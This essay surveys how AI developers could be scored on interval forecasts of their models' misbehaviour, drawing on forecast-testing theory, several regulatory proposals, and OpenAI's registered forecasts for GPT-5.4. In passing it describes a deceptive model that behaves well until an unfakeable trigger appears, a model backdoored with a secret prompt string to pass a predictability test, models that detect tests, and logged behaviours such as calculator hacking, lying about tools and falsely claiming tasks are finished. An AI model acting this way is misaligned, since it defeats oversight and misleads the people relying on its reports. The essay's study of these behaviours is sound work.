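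A developer can reach any coverage a regulator asks for by mixing infinite intervals with ones too narrow to contain the outcome. For 95% coverage, 95 of every 100 intervals would be infinite. Statisticians use the same trick to check their own measures. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" that mixes infinite and empty intervals in a fixed cycle, so coverage returns to the target at the end of every cycle, whatever the data.

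Another mixture is harder to spot. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves that a forecaster can give an empty interval at random some of the time, widen the rest to compensate, and still reach the stated level. For 80% coverage, one forecast in ten could be empty if the other nine were 89% intervals. This can even reduce the average width. Suppose a forecaster's central estimate is always 10 too low and its intervals are symmetric around that estimate. An interval must then be at least 20 wide to contain the outcome. If the forecaster gives a 20-wide interval eight times in ten and a single point otherwise, coverage is 80% and the average width falls from 20 to 16. A regulator who looked at coverage and average width separately would count this as an improvement.

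The regulator wants each interval to have a 95% chance of containing its outcome. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) points out that a forecaster can guarantee this only under some assumptions about the data, and that 95% coverage on average over time is a weaker guarantee. Scoring each forecast by how far off it was exposes the crudest mixtures of wide and narrow intervals. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) shows this with quantile loss, which is closely related to the interval score. On some simple data, a forecaster who mixes the widest and narrowest intervals falls further behind a sensible fixed interval with every round.

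### What a fixed fine does

A regulator might instead charge for width and fine every miss by the same amount. This stops unlimited intervals, but the developer will then ignore the stated level. Suppose each unit of width costs the developer c, each miss costs F, and the developer's beliefs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the developer extends the interval slightly at one end, it avoids the fine only when the outcome lands in the newly covered strip. The chance of that depends on the height of the bell curve at the interval's edge. Write φ for the standard bell curve and z for the half-width divided by σ. Each extra unit at one end then saves Fφ(z)/σ in expected fines and costs c, so the developer stops widening when

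φ(z) = cσ/F.

The stated level doesn't appear in this equation. The developer will choose the same interval whether the regulator asked for 80% or 99%.

| Fine F, as a multiple of cσ | Best half-width | Chance that the interval contains the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.72σ | 99.3% |
| 10 | 1.66σ | 90% |
| 5 | 1.18σ | 76% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0% |

A regulator could get 80% intervals by setting the fine at 5.7 times cσ, but it would have to know σ, the uncertainty the interval was supposed to reveal. The developer's uncertainty also changes from one forecast to the next. If the fine starts at 10 times cσ and stays fixed while σ doubles, the multiple falls to 5 and coverage drops from 90% to 76%. If σ instead quadruples, the developer does best to state a single point and pay the fine every time. A fixed fine therefore produces the least reliable intervals for the quantities hardest to predict.

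The interval score avoids this because its penalty grows with how far the outcome falls outside the interval. Widening the interval then improves the expected score until the chance of an outcome beyond each end falls to α/2, whatever the value of σ.

That result holds only if the developer cares about nothing but the score. Suppose a narrow, reassuring interval also helps sales, and the business lost per unit of width matters as much to the developer as the score penalty. The total penalty for widening is then 2 per unit instead of 1, so the developer stops widening when the chance of an outcome beyond each end is α instead of α/2. Its "80%" intervals will contain the outcome 60% of the time. The consequences attached to the score have to be large compared with what the developer can gain from a reassuring forecast.

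### Calibration without knowledge

A developer might also state probabilities for yes-or-no events, such as whether a misbehaviour rate will exceed some limit. The theory of cheating on such forecasts usually uses rain as its example. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a tester who compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. An ignorant forecaster can pass by saying 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days and 0% whenever they add up to more. After the first day, this amounts to predicting with certainty that tomorrow will be like today. The sum of the forecasts stays within half a day of the number of wet days, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency of rain.

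A calibration test is stricter because it groups the days by stated probability. It should rain on nearly all the days when the forecaster said 100%. No fixed rule can guarantee a pass. An opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather can make the forecaster fail by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits the general result to Oakes.

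Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can be almost certain of good calibration in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random. This holds even if an opponent chooses each day's weather after seeing all the earlier forecasts. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), the first version of the result dates from 1991, and several journals turned it down without review because it "cannot be true".

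Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker". The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster may state only probabilities of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. The forecaster's loss is the calibration error, which is the average gap between each stated probability and the frequency of rain on the days the forecaster stated it.

Suppose first that the rainmaker has to reveal its plan, which may include tossing coins. The forecaster can then work out each day's probability of rain under the plan and round it to the nearest 10%. Rounding adds at most 5 percentage points of error, and over enough days luck adds no more than about another 5, so the calibration error is at most 10 points.

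The last step uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which applies to games with finitely many moves where both players may randomise. If a player has a good reply to every plan the opponent might reveal, the player also has a single randomised plan that does equally well against all of them. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to see the rainmaker's plan. Hart stresses that this doesn't follow from ordinary logic, just as every child having a mother doesn't mean that one woman is the mother of all children.

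The proof also shows that N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points, and 8,000 days at most 5. With only twenty forecasts, the guarantee is no better than 50 points, which anyone can achieve by always saying 50%. Hart proves that a cheating method exists but doesn't construct one. Other researchers have published explicit methods.

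### Why a stricter test doesn't help

An ignorant forecaster can also pass tests other than calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved this for every test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and rarely rejects someone who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. If the test passes such an expert 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass 95% of the time on any sequence of outcomes. The reasoning is the same as in the rainmaker game. A forecaster who knew the opponent's plan could state the true probabilities and pass, so some randomised forecasting plan passes without that knowledge.

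Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to testers who can collect data for as long as they like and reject the forecaster at any point. They made three assumptions:

- The test is unlikely to reject the true probabilities.
- The forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several.
- The verdict depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made.

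They also describe the theorem as a contract, which is close to the rule proposed for AI developers. Suppose an honest expert who knows the true probabilities would still fail the test 5% of the time, and the fine for failing is $100 million. The expert expects to lose $5 million in fines and will sign only if the fee is at least that much. An ignorant forecaster can keep the risk of failing barely above 5%, so any fee above $5 million attracts that forecaster too. A larger fine doesn't separate the two, because the expert then needs a larger fee. The argument assumes that the ignorant forecaster judges the contract by its worst case, and that the expert must be willing to sign whatever the true probabilities are.

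The third assumption is the easiest for a tester to drop, at least in theory. The tester can require a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible run of outcomes, and use the forecasts for situations that haven't arisen. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass by strategy. But the test can take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster, according to the review *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011). An AI developer could publish a few conditional forecasts, such as one rate if most users are programmers and another if they are not, but it could never cover every possible run of outcomes.

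### Comparing two forecasters

A tester has more power when there are two forecasters. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies the probabilities they gave to what happened, then picks the forecaster with the larger product. Suppose one forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, the other gives them 50%, and eight of them happen. The first forecaster's product is about seven times the second's. A tester who initially thought each was equally likely to be the expert would now be 87% sure it was the first.

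Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, extended the calibration test to compare forecasters with each other. They check, for example, how often the event happened when one forecaster said 40% and the other said 30%. It can't have happened both 40% and 30% of the time on those occasions, so if the disagreement recurs often enough, at least one forecaster must fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run. An ignorant rival fails unless the truth belongs to a set of possibilities that is small in a technical sense.

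The comparison assumes that somebody knows the truth, but before a release the developer and an outside evaluator may both be guessing. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version for this case. Two ignorant forecasters can almost never both pass it unless they coordinate their random choices, but it sometimes fails a true expert. Foster and Vohra add that if a forecaster knows a rival's method in advance, the comparison becomes one more known test, which the forecaster can pass without knowing anything. An evaluator and a developer should therefore submit their forecasts without seeing each other's.

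### Limiting theories and computing power

A tester can also refuse to consider some kinds of theory. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012) admit only theories whose long-run frequencies a forecaster can learn from data. The expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction, and an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate the test. But the tester rejects an expert whose correct theory is outside the permitted class. Stewart proposed a milder concession, in which the tester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely and accepts a small chance of failing a true expert.

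Some restrictions on the allowed theories don't fully prevent manipulation. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) limits the theories to those in which the order of outcomes doesn't matter, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. A sound test then exists for unlimited data, but a forecaster can still manipulate any test that uses a finite amount. A very tight restriction makes the expert unnecessary, because a tester who knew that the outcomes were independent draws with a fixed probability could estimate that probability from the record alone. This approach also suits AI developers poorly, because each new model may behave in ways that no existing theory covers.

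The theorems place no limit on how much computing the ignorant forecaster does. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra 2006, published 2009) describes a test that exploits this. The tester reads the record of wet and dry days as a code for a large number followed by a list of possible prime factors. The forecaster fails if the list is correct and the forecaster had given it a very low probability. Someone who states the true probabilities seldom fails, because events with a very low true probability seldom happen. An ignorant forecaster who could pass on every sequence could also factor any number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

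This is of little practical help to a regulator, because misbehaviour rates don't encode factorisations and researchers have found fast ways to cheat ordinary calibration tests.

### Beating a baseline

Scoring forecasts against a baseline is the most practical way to stop a forecaster who knows nothing from passing. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives an example in which wet and dry days alternate. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on the right days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. Foster and Hart therefore argue for judging expertise by the Brier score instead of calibration, which a forecaster can always make look good.

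A regulator can't decide whether to pass a forecaster from a proper score alone. Foster and Vohra point out that the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are, which the tester doesn't know. The regulator can avoid this problem by using a baseline and checking only whether the forecaster did better than a simple alternative.

No ignorant forecaster can guarantee beating the baseline. If the baseline happens to state the true probabilities, nobody can expect a better score under a proper scoring rule, so no recipe beats it on every sequence. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply because it covers only tests that an expert who knows the truth will pass, and even that expert will fail to beat a baseline that is already correct. A regulator can accept this, since a forecast that only repeats "the same as last time" adds nothing, however well informed its author is.

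An ignorant forecaster can still beat the baseline by luck over a short record, so the regulator needs to collect enough forecasts or require a margin. A good score can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. Foster and Vohra describe fund managers who use financial derivatives to earn steady returns for years while taking on a small risk of an enormous loss. An AI developer that ignored a rare, severe failure in its forecasts could likewise beat the baseline until the failure happened.

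### What the theorems leave open

These theorems concern long sequences and worst cases. They show that a test can't rule out an ignorant forecaster who has studied it, but not that real forecasters behave this way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic pundits, which Foster and Vohra quote, suggests that many don't. Between 1985 and 2005, optimists gave an average probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. These experts did badly on a test that they could in principle have passed with no knowledge. They may not have cared about calibration, whereas a developer facing a fine would. But the banks and company managers who faced penalties for misses responded with simple biases, and there is no sign that they used randomised strategies.

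### Choosing the questions

A forecaster who can choose what to forecast can pass without any of this mathematics. Suppose a developer states 80% intervals for ten dangerous behaviours and five of the outcomes fall outside, when only about two should. It then adds 15 forecasts of quantities that hardly ever change, with intervals wide enough never to miss. The developer now has five misses in 25 forecasts, which is exactly 80% coverage, but its intervals for the dangerous behaviours are as bad as before.

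Averaging a proper score doesn't solve the problem, because forecasters score better on easy questions. Comparing each forecast with a baseline for the same question removes most of this advantage. The developer can still choose questions to which it already knows the answer, perhaps from an internal trial that outsiders haven't seen. It would beat the baseline honestly, but the record would be little evidence of how well it forecasts anything else.

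The regulator can prevent this by choosing the questions, or by drawing them at random from a long list after the developer has committed to answering. It also needs a rule for unanswered questions, because otherwise a developer could leave out the forecasts it was least sure of. The Basel Committee counts a day with no estimate as a miss, and an AI regulator could do the same or enter a deliberately poor forecast on the developer's behalf.

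### Prizes for the best forecaster

Rewarding only the top forecaster encourages exaggeration, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If they all say 60%, they tie and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one says 100% instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever the event happens, which raises their chance of the prize to 60% even though their expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40.

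Saying 61% would have been enough against nine honest rivals. Once the rivals exaggerate too, each forecaster has a reason to go further, and some will do better by betting against the event. The published forecasts would then be more extreme than anyone's beliefs. Olszewski and Sandroni cite several economic models in which professional forecasters have reasons to report strategically, including one by Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999).

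A public league table of AI developers could have this effect if customers or regulators noticed only who came first. A rule that spared the most accurate developer an inspection could have it too. Comparing a developer with an outside evaluator carries the same risk when the reward depends only on which of them wins. Scoring many independent forecasts reduces the risk, since the gambles tend to cancel out and the penalty for exaggerating remains. A regulator can avoid the problem more directly by rewarding each developer in proportion to the improvement in its own score, whatever its rank.

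## Proposals to test AI developers on their predictions

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is the most detailed proposal for testing how well AI developers predict their models' behaviour. In these tests, which Chan calls prediction evaluations, the regulator chooses the questions so that developers can't forecast only what is easy. Other writers have proposed banning models that their makers can't predict, or imposing precautions when a forecast looks bad enough. None of these writers would score developers on their stated intervals, but each has had to decide who forecasts, what they forecast and what happens when they are wrong.

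### Prediction evaluations

A company tests its model before release, but users then make requests that no tester thought of. Chan argues that if the company can't predict how the model will do on a new set of tests, it probably can't predict how the model will behave among users either. He imagines a licensing system in which developers need approval to release high-risk models:

1. The developer submits its model and its own test results.
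2. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind of task, with a wider variety of inputs.
3. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer's staff in detail, but keeps them in a monitored environment where they can't run the tests.
4. For each test, the developer answers yes or no to whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator compares these answers with the model's actual results.

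If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing or require closer monitoring after release. It could also block the release, or further training, until the developer did well on a later round.

Such a regulator could test a developer before its model reached the public, and could write as many tests as it needed. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, a random guesser passes about 6% of the time, and a developer who is right 70% of the time passes only about 61% of the time. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 60, the guesser passes about 3% of the time and the developer about 99%. These figures assume that the answers are independent.

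High accuracy is weak evidence of skill when most outcomes are the same, as with Finley's tornado forecasts. Chan also suggests a better baseline than chance, which is the forecasts of a control group of outsiders who know only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

The regulator also has to decide how much to reveal about the tests and how else to limit the developer's predictions. It could describe the tests only in general terms, or limit the time and computing power the developer can use. It could also make the new tests less like the old ones, for instance by asking about different chemical weapons. Chan warns that if the limits are too tight, nobody could predict the results of even a well-understood model.

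### Whether predictions add anything to more testing

Chan doubts that testing developers on their predictions is worth the effort. A developer unsure about its model could run more tests, and if those also suggested that the model was safe, the developer's wrong predictions might not matter. This argument is reasonable for the conditions the tests cover, but real conditions vary too much for anyone to test them all, and a record of predictions provides some evidence about the untested ones. Making predictions also adds little work if the regulator is going to run the extra tests anyway.

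He also worries that accuracy may hardly vary between developers or between models. If nobody can predict test results, a single study could show that, and repeating it for each model would add little. Only data can settle this, and Chan suggests that developers start collecting it in internal trials, where little is at stake. Several teams could predict the same tests. If they all predicted poorly, that would still justify wider safety margins for everyone. Williams and colleagues have since tried registering forecasts, though only at OpenAI.

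Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had raised a more basic objection in March 2023, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. A developer who can predict how a model behaves in testable cases may not be able to predict how it behaves in the cases that matter most. A deceptive model might behave well until it saw a signal that testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. The developer could accurately predict everything the model did before that signal and still have no warning of what it would do afterward. Hubinger added that a developer could predict well by training a similar model and observing it, without understanding either one.

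The first point seriously limits what any record of forecasts can show about rare, deliberate deception. It applies much less to forecasts of common misbehaviour, such as false claims about work done, because a regulator can measure the rate that the developer predicted. The second point matters less for stated intervals, because a published range is useful if it is reliable, however the developer arrived at it.

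### When underestimates cost more

A developer that wrongly says its model can't help build a weapon may cause far more harm than one that wrongly says it can. A regulator might therefore penalise underestimates more heavily, but Chan points out that developers would then have a strong incentive to overestimate. A developer would answer "yes" even when it thought its model probably couldn't help, much as a forecaster with a low threshold issues tornado warnings when a tornado is unlikely. A "yes" could then mean anything from a remote possibility to near certainty.

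Chan offers two remedies. The regulator could judge the reasoning behind each prediction and mark down estimates that rest on vague or faulty arguments. Bank supervisors do something similar when they ask a bank to explain its misses, but judging the reasoning requires expert staff and rewards developers who argue well. Alternatively, the regulator could penalise developers that consistently overestimate across several rounds.

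The second remedy works badly with yes-or-no answers. Suppose a developer believes that its model has a 20% chance of succeeding at each of ten dangerous tasks. The most accurate answer is "no" to all ten. The developer should expect about two of those answers to be wrong, all of them underestimates, so a regulator looking for bias would find it even though the developer answered honestly. If the developer could state 20% for each task, two successes in ten would match its forecast.

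With intervals, the regulator can penalise underestimates more heavily and still get honest answers, as long as it specifies how cautious the interval should be. For example, it might ask for an 80% interval with a 5% chance that the misbehaviour rate is higher and a 15% chance that it is lower. The interval score stays proper if the penalty is 1/0.05 = 20 for each unit the actual rate falls above the interval and 1/0.15, or about 6.7, for each unit it falls below, instead of 10 on both sides. The developer then scores best by setting the upper end where it sees a 5% chance of a higher rate, so readers know how cautious the interval is.

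### A ban on unpredictable models

Alexander Turner, another AI safety researcher, proposed a much stricter rule in June 2023, in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Turner wanted developers to predict those probabilities without running the model, on prompts supplied by the government. After "In the year 2042, humans finally", a developer might predict 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved". Developers could use other AI models to help only if they could predict those models equally well. A developer whose average error exceeded a fixed tolerance could not deploy the model. Turner suggested that developers might also have to pass the test at intervals during training.

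These predictions are single numbers, so a developer cannot express doubt about them. Under Turner's rule, a developer that admits it has no idea fails in the same way as one that is confidently wrong. A rule on stated intervals penalises overconfidence instead, and a developer that does not know the answer can state a wide range, although doing so worsens its score somewhat.

Turner thought that probably no one could predict even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, without serious effort and a research breakthrough. He welcomed a long delay to new models. But he shared the worry that developers might fail the test however well they understood their models, and suggested starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it over time.

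Commenters on the post found ways a developer could cheat. It could train its model to act very simply unless a prompt began with a secret string, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Turner said this concerned him. A developer could also train the model to rely on common word pairs just enough to pass, though Turner expected that to damage the model's performance. Measuring misbehaviour in real use would defeat the first trick, because the model has to work normally for customers.

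Another commenter noted that the rule would let a developer release a harmful model as long as it had correctly predicted the harm. Turner agreed and said the test covered only predictability. Others doubted that any government would restrict a valuable industry with a test whose link to public safety was so hard to explain.

Hubinger repeated his objection with a more specific case, in which a deceptive AI could imitate ordinary web text throughout the test. A developer that was good at predicting web text would pass, but the AI would do something entirely unexpected once it had a chance to act against people. Turner replied that very precise predictions would probably require some knowledge of the model's inner workings, but on 26 June he withdrew the claim that passing was enough to make deployment acceptable. In March 2024 he stopped endorsing the proposal because he no longer believed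 in deceptive alignment, the hypothesis that a model might behave well in training to conceal different goals.

### Forecasts that trigger precautions

A forecast can also have consequences before anyone knows whether it was right. *The Evals Gap* (2024), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, warned that evaluators had no principled way to establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. It noted that users had broken through the safeguards of almost every recent model within hours or days of release, despite developers' extensive testing.

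In the discussion of that post, Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn agreed that evaluators couldn't offer guarantees, but thought they could forecast a range. They might estimate what a model could do if someone spent $1 million on improving it over the four years after release. If the 95% upper bound of the forecast exceeded an agreed level of capability, the model would be treated differently.

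Suppose the agreed level is a score of 60 on a test of dangerous skills, and the central forecast is 40. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the upper bound is about 56 and the precautions don't apply. If the standard deviation is 15, the bound rises to about 65 and they do. A developer would gain by studying its model more closely, but would gain just as much by claiming more certainty than it had. Banks are similarly tempted to understate their value at risk to save capital. Hobbhahn hoped that evaluators would learn from how wrong their earlier forecasts had been, but he suggested no penalty for a miss, which the trigger would need if developers made the forecasts.

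Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds, and can't reliably forecast what future models will do. Their point about upper bounds rules out guarantees, but not 95% bounds, which can be wrong one time in twenty and still be honest. Their doubt about forecasting is harder to answer. Another participant in the Apollo discussion observed that much depends on whether new techniques for getting more out of a model bring small, regular gains or occasional tenfold leaps, and that nobody yet knew which. If leaps are common, an honest upper bound might be so high that nearly every powerful model would trigger the precautions.

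In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes moving forecasting from developers to a government or outside agency, which would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one to twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. If the probability were high enough, development would pause until the forecast risk of resuming had fallen. Abaluck doesn't set a threshold, but says a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly be too high.

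He specifies the questions as precisely as a betting contract. One example is the probability of an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without enhanced safeguards. But a pause would prevent the release, so nobody could check the forecast. Even after a release, a disaster with a forecast probability of 10% would usually not happen, so its absence would be little evidence of whether the forecast was right.

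Abaluck would therefore check the forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates, test scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. He would also compare them with people who have strong forecasting records. In his analysis, the best AI models had become about as accurate as the median member of the public but were behind the best human forecasters. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on long-term, vague ones. Abaluck's precise wording deals with the vagueness, but a forecaster who predicts test scores well may still not predict disasters well.

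| Proposal | Who forecasts | What they forecast | Form of the forecast | Who checks | What follows a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | Developer | Results of the regulator's tests | Yes or no | Regulator | More testing, conditions or a blocked release if accuracy is poor |
| Turner | Developer | The model's next-token probabilities | Single numbers | Government | No deployment if the average error is too large |
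| Hobbhahn | Evaluators | Capabilities after release | Range with a 95% upper bound | Not specified | No penalty, but lessons for later forecasts |
| Abaluck | AI forecasters run by an agency | Disasters and more frequent events | Single probabilities | The agency, by comparison with human forecasters | No penalty, though developers face penalties for hiding information |

### Registering expectations

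Proposals from 2025 and 2026 are mostly for companies and evaluators to put their expectations on record. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that companies disclose a model's expected capability level before training it, either publicly or to governments. Outsiders could check that expectation against the planned computing power and data, and later against the finished model. Belfield expects companies to resist publishing some of this information because it could help competitors, and he proposes no score or penalty for wrong expectations.

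*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and several other papers call for it. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends requiring it for AI research in general, but notes that it can lengthen projects and add stress. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators register the performance they expect, relative to a baseline, before each run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that they register the types of harm, the lowest rates they could detect and their decision criteria before the release decision. It adds that only independent evaluation can address a developer's conflict of interest. These records would make it harder to reinterpret results afterwards, and a regulator would need them to score predictions.

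*The Little Scientist* (2026) questions whether scoring would help. In its experiments, AI agents wrote algorithms and registered intervals for the scores they expected. The agents were systematically too optimistic. Even when an algorithm was good enough to keep, its score fell outside the interval a third or more of the time, and calibration never improved during a run. The paper warns that judging agents on their predictions would give them a second target to optimise, which might not be linked to the quality of their work. A developer could likewise become good at forecasting without making its models safer, so a regulator would still need separate limits on misbehaviour.

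In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI company pay an entry fee and choose a licence that sets how much it can earn for each possible result on the regulator's tests. This is meant to make companies that break the regulator's requirement expect to lose money and those that meet it expect to profit. The researchers prove that this is possible only if a company can't meet the requirement by mixing models that each break it. Suppose a model must answer at least 60% of questions correctly in both English and Spanish. One model scores 90% in English and 40% in Spanish, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a company that assigns each question to one of them at random averages 65% in both languages.

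A rule requiring exactly 80% coverage would have the same flaw, because a developer could meet it by mixing uselessly wide and uselessly narrow intervals. The theorem of Singh and colleagues implies that no set of licences of this kind could enforce such a rule perfectly. A limit on the expected interval score avoids the problem, because the expected score of a mixture always lies between the scores of its parts, so combining two failing forecasters can't produce a passing one.

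## OpenAI's registered forecasts of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4

In March 2026 Williams and colleagues at OpenAI registered forecasts of how often the company's new model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave in ChatGPT, and later compared them with what the model did. They cite Chan's proposal for prediction evaluations, but no regulator asked for these forecasts or could act on them. The team chose the questions, made the forecasts and graded the outcomes itself. The forecasts had no ranges, so nobody can directly count how often the outcomes fell outside them, but the published results show how wide well-calibrated intervals would have had to be.

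### Replaying real conversations

The team uses a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes real conversations between users and the previous model, GPT-5.2, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another AI model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If it finds 20 cases of harassment in 200,000 replies, the forecast for harassment is 10 per 100,000. After the release, the team runs the same check on GPT-5.4's replies to real users to find the production rate, which is how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs in real use.

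The forecasts drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, and the production rates on about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March. Eleven of the 20 categories are mostly types of content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. One of these is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that a simulation would have revealed it before that model's release.

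Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, which would make the forecasts too low. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The figure was at least 98.9% for conventional tests.

### How close the forecasts came

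The table lists all 20 forecasts, from least to most accurate. The last column gives the factor by which each forecast was too low or too high.

| Behaviour (rates per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 too low |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 too low |
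| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 too low |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 too low |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 too low |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 too low |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 too low |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 too low |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 too high |
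| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 too high |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 too high |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 too high |
| Remarking that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 too high |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 too low |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 too low |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 too high |
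| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 too high |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between 60 forecasts and production rates. The team made 40 of those forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when those models were already in use. Some of the behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who knows roughly which ones are common will get a high correlation. For the 20 behaviours in the table, GPT-5.4's production rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

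The forecasts were better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among forbidden kinds of content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, though the simulation was right about all four. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

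The simulation fared less well in the registered comparison with a baseline, which was the forecast that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The team scored each forecast based on the probability it gave to the observed number of cases, using a proper scoring rule. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two thirds of the time.

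The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed. Its forecast was closer than the baseline in eight of the 11 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Lying about tools became three times as common in GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

The average also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have beaten the baseline if fabricated facts had been left out. The team's registered scoring rule gives more weight to common behaviours than to rare ones, although the team was mainly concerned about being wrong by a large factor. A regulator would have to choose the scoring rule in advance, because that choice can determine which forecast scores better.

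The worst error, on calculator hacking, seems to have come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. To separate the two causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the simulator and compared the simulated behaviour with the model's real behaviour. Most of the largest errors remained, even though the simulator was now using messages that users had sent to GPT-5.4. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served real users, which it says it has since fixed. It estimates that with a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

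### Intervals that would have held

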